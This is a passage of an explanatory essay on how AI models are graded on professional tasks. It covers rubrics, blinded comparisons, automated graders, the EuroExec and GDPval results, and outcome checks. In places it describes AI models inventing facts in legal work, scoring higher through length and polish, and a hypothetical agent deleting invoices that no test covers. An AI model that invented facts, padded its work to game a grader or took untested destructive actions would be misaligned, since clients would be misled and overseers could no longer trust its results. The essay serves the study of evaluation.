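But the AI's caution about acetaminophen earns no points, because the physician didn't think of it. More seriously, the reply that recommends unlimited acetaminophen scores as high as the physician's, even though following it could be dangerous. The physician could add a criterion that deducts points for this mistake, but no list will cover every mistake an AI system might make.

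A benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey includes a check for invented facts that can catch ones the rubric's author didn't anticipate. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, AI systems read case documents and produce legal work such as memos and deposition summaries for 120 private tasks, each graded on 44 to 90 criteria. Harvey found that when experts chose between two otherwise thorough responses, invented facts were a main reason for their choice. The benchmark therefore has one AI judge search the work for false statements and a second try to dismiss each accusation. A task with even one serious invention scores zero, however many criteria it meets. The check covers claims about the case documents but not references to statutes and court decisions, so a made-up precedent could get through unless a criterion happens to cover it.

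The main score also requires work to meet every criterion, so a single wrong criterion could make good work fail. If 1% of criteria are wrong, and the errors are scattered at random, about 42% of rubrics with 55 criteria contain at least one error. Artificial Analysis also reports how often work misses no more than one or two criteria, which would help a reader spot this problem.

### EuroExec, where practitioners scored higher than AI

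Models can still fall well short of experts' standards. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business professionals write 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. The questions are specific to European markets. A German staffing decision, for example, may require a step involving the works council, which represents employees. The professional who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer would do.

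Two evaluators graded every answer without knowing who or what wrote it. They marked which checklist items each answer met, scored five general qualities such as reasoning and clarity from 1 to 5, and ranked all the answers. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 on the general qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 of the questions, the evaluators also graded an answer by a human expert.

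| Who answered | Solved | Ranked first | General qualities | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 74.2% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 49.5% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 22.5% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 9.4% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 7.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 5.0% | 3.41 | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 5.7% | 3.04 | 37.8% |

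Part of the experts' advantage comes from having written the 33 questions and checklists themselves, so they were likely to meet nearly all of their own criteria. They led Claude Fable 5 by 33 points on the checklist but by only 0.19 points out of 5 on general qualities, where knowing the checklist helps less. A fairer test would use professionals who had never seen the checklist, and who might miss many of the same items as the models.

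Question selection also worked against AI. Arnal and colleagues kept a question only if a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met at most 60% of its checklist on average, but they applied no such filter to the human answers. Question writers had to revise the question, the checklist or both until the model scored low enough, which took about 30 attempts. Some revisions probably made the problems harder, but others may have produced checklists of things that only their writer would think to mention.

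The rankings are better evidence for the experts, whose answers came first in 49 of 66. Evaluators could rank an answer first even if it didn't meet the checklist, though seeing the checklist may have influenced them. The evaluators didn't agree with each other especially closely. The correlation between two evaluators' rankings was 0.34, which means they put about 67% of pairs in the same order, not far from the 71% agreement among GDPval's graders.

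The checklists are also useful without a comparison to humans. If a plan for cutting staff in Germany leaves out a legally required consultation, the client has a problem, whether or not another consultant would have remembered it. The best model missed more than a third of the items experienced people considered essential, and reasoning was the models' weakest general quality. A developer can decide which of the missed items matter. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, which may miss fewer.

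Claude Fable 5 thus did worse than human experts in EuroExec two months after GDPval-AA had rated it 818 points above human work. The results are compatible because the benchmarks tested models under different conditions. GDPval-AA's models had web access, could run code and produced files for AI judges to compare. EuroExec's models answered a single prompt without tools, and human judges graded them on checklists that a weaker model had failed. Both benchmarks test professional work, but neither result justifies a general claim that AI is better or worse than professionals.

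### One developer behind the benchmark, the grader and the model

OpenAI created GDPval, recruited its professionals and graders, trained its automated grader, and builds models that compete on it. It also wrote HealthBench Professional, whose official grader is an OpenAI model. Critics call this circular. The main concern is bias rather than cheating. If OpenAI's staff like short memos with clear headings, they may select tasks and graders that favor such memos and also train their models to write them. OpenAI's models would then score well without anyone having planned it.

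In OpenAI's own 2025 results, a model from its competitor Anthropic ranked first. This is good evidence against OpenAI simply favoring its own models, but weaker evidence against shared taste, since Anthropic may have similar ideas about what good work looks like.

Another reply is that outsiders can repeat the test. Artificial Analysis uses GDPval's tasks with judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so no single company controls the grading. But it grades HealthBench and HealthBench Professional with OpenAI models, so an independent test can still use part of the developer's method.

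A panel of AI judges from different companies also solves only part of the problem. For Harvey's benchmark, Artificial Analysis tested whether judges favored models from their own family and found minimal bias. But if all three judges favor AI writing, that test won't detect it. To check for this, an evaluator could have outside experts grade a few hundred pairs of human and AI work that the AI judges had already compared. If the AI judges chose AI work much more often than the experts did, a rating "above human" would partly reflect the judges' bias.

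### Length, polish and recognizable style

Long answers tend to score higher on rubrics, because every extra statement is another chance to meet a criterion. A reply that warned the warfarin patient about twenty things would score well on almost any list of precautions, though the patient might miss the one about ibuprofen. HealthBench Professional therefore deducts points for length. EuroExec instead includes concision in its communication score, which had the weakest correlation with the other scores. Arnal and colleagues suggest that short answers may gain points for communication and lose them elsewhere.

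Polish can matter as much as length in comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval partly because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% to 48% of the time with PDFs, spreadsheets and slides but only 14% with plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so format may not fully explain the difference.

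They also gave GPT-5 a longer prompt telling it to check its work, especially the formatting. This eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain was deserved, because stray black squares make a report unfit to send to a client. But a single win rate combines appearance and substance. In another of its benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis grades success on the task with a rubric and uses separate comparisons for the quality of the analysis and the presentation, so readers can see whether a model leads because of its analysis or its presentation.

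Graders may also recognize unlabeled AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Recognition could help or hurt a model, depending on how the grader feels about AI. The effect may be modest, since members of the public rated medical replies only slightly lower when told that a chatbot had written them. Evaluators could measure it by asking graders to guess who or what wrote each piece and comparing win rates for right and wrong guesses.

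### Automated graders and the experts they imitate

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. If the experts are right 82% of the time, as estimated above, and the grader's errors are independent of theirs, the grader is right about 75% of the time. That makes it useful for quick checks during development, but OpenAI still recommends expert grading, and the grader can't grade some of the 220 public tasks.

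*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organization RAND, suggests that simple automated grading works best. It compared five ways for a language model to apply a rubric. The simplest gives the model the whole rubric and the answer in one prompt and asks for a score. The other four have a model rewrite the rubric first, check one item at a time, split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, or adjust the prompt automatically using synthetic examples. The researchers tested the methods on school essays, biology answers, AI agents' attempts to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests, all of which experts had already scored.

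The simplest method came closest to the experts, with an average error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the automated graders RAND used as a baseline. Splitting the rubric into subcriteria consistently did worse than simpler approaches, so a more detailed rubric doesn't necessarily lead to better grading. Checking items one at a time sometimes helped when the model was smaller or the task had a long list.

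In several cases, the simplest method also matched or beat people without expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost. RAND calls this part of the study a small pilot. In it, three administrative assistants graded essays and three research assistants graded biology answers.

RAND's results provide little evidence about how well automated graders judge work that is better than an expert's. The essays came from students in grades 6 to 12, and the biology answers from Mistral-7B, a small and old model, so the experts who scored them could probably see most of what was wrong. GDPval-AA's judges, however, may have to choose between two pieces of work that are both better than a professional's. Dev and colleagues also counted any difference from the experts' scores as an error, although they acknowledge that human graders make mistakes, so an automated grader that detected an error the experts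 had missed would have looked less accurate. The automated graders they tested, such as GPT-4.1, are also out of date.

### Checks by outcome or proof

For some tasks, evaluators can check the result instead of comparing answers. AutomationBench, which Artificial Analysis also runs, gives AI agents office work in simulated business software, and a program then checks the software's final state. Some checks are objectives the agent has to achieve, and others are guardrails, conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. If an agent has to email every customer with an overdue invoice, for example, an objective would be that those customers received the email, and a guardrail would be that nobody else did. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero on the task.

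The agent's style doesn't affect the result, and there are many ways to pass. But someone has to write the checks, and like a rubric, they cover only what their author thought to include. If the author didn't think to test whether the agent had deleted old invoices along the way, an agent that deleted them would pass. Checks can also be wrong. Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 computing tasks with automatic tests, has already had an update that changed only the tests.

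Outcomes are harder to use in medicine and law because they depend partly on luck. Most patients who take one ibuprofen with warfarin will not have a serious bleed, so an evaluator who looked at a single patient would usually conclude that dangerous advice was fine. Seeing the difference requires outcomes from many real patients. A proof, like the one for faster multiplication, doesn't depend on luck, but few practical questions can be settled by proof.

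The table compares these methods by which problems with matching a reference answer they repair and which problems remain.

| Method | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded comparison with expert graders | The AI can beat the expert, and its wording doesn't have to match | Improvements that graders don't recognize; the effects of length, polish and style; the opponent's writing conditions; no measure of whether either answer is good enough |
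| Blinded comparison with automated graders | The same, at a cost low enough to test every new model | Tastes and errors that AI judges share; ratings that extrapolate beyond the comparisons made |
| Expert-written rubric | Different answers can earn full marks, and developers can see what an answer missed | Anything the author didn't foresee; the author's mistakes and priorities; rewards for length |
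| Rubric with a check against source documents | Catches invented facts that no criterion mentions | Errors about anything outside the documents, such as case law |
| Check by outcome | Needs no reference answer, and style doesn't matter | Side effects that nobody tests for; faulty tests; luck, when there are few cases; tasks with no measurable outcome |
| Check by proof | Can overrule experts, even when they all share a misconception | Whether the proof answers the question that was asked; most questions outside mathematics |
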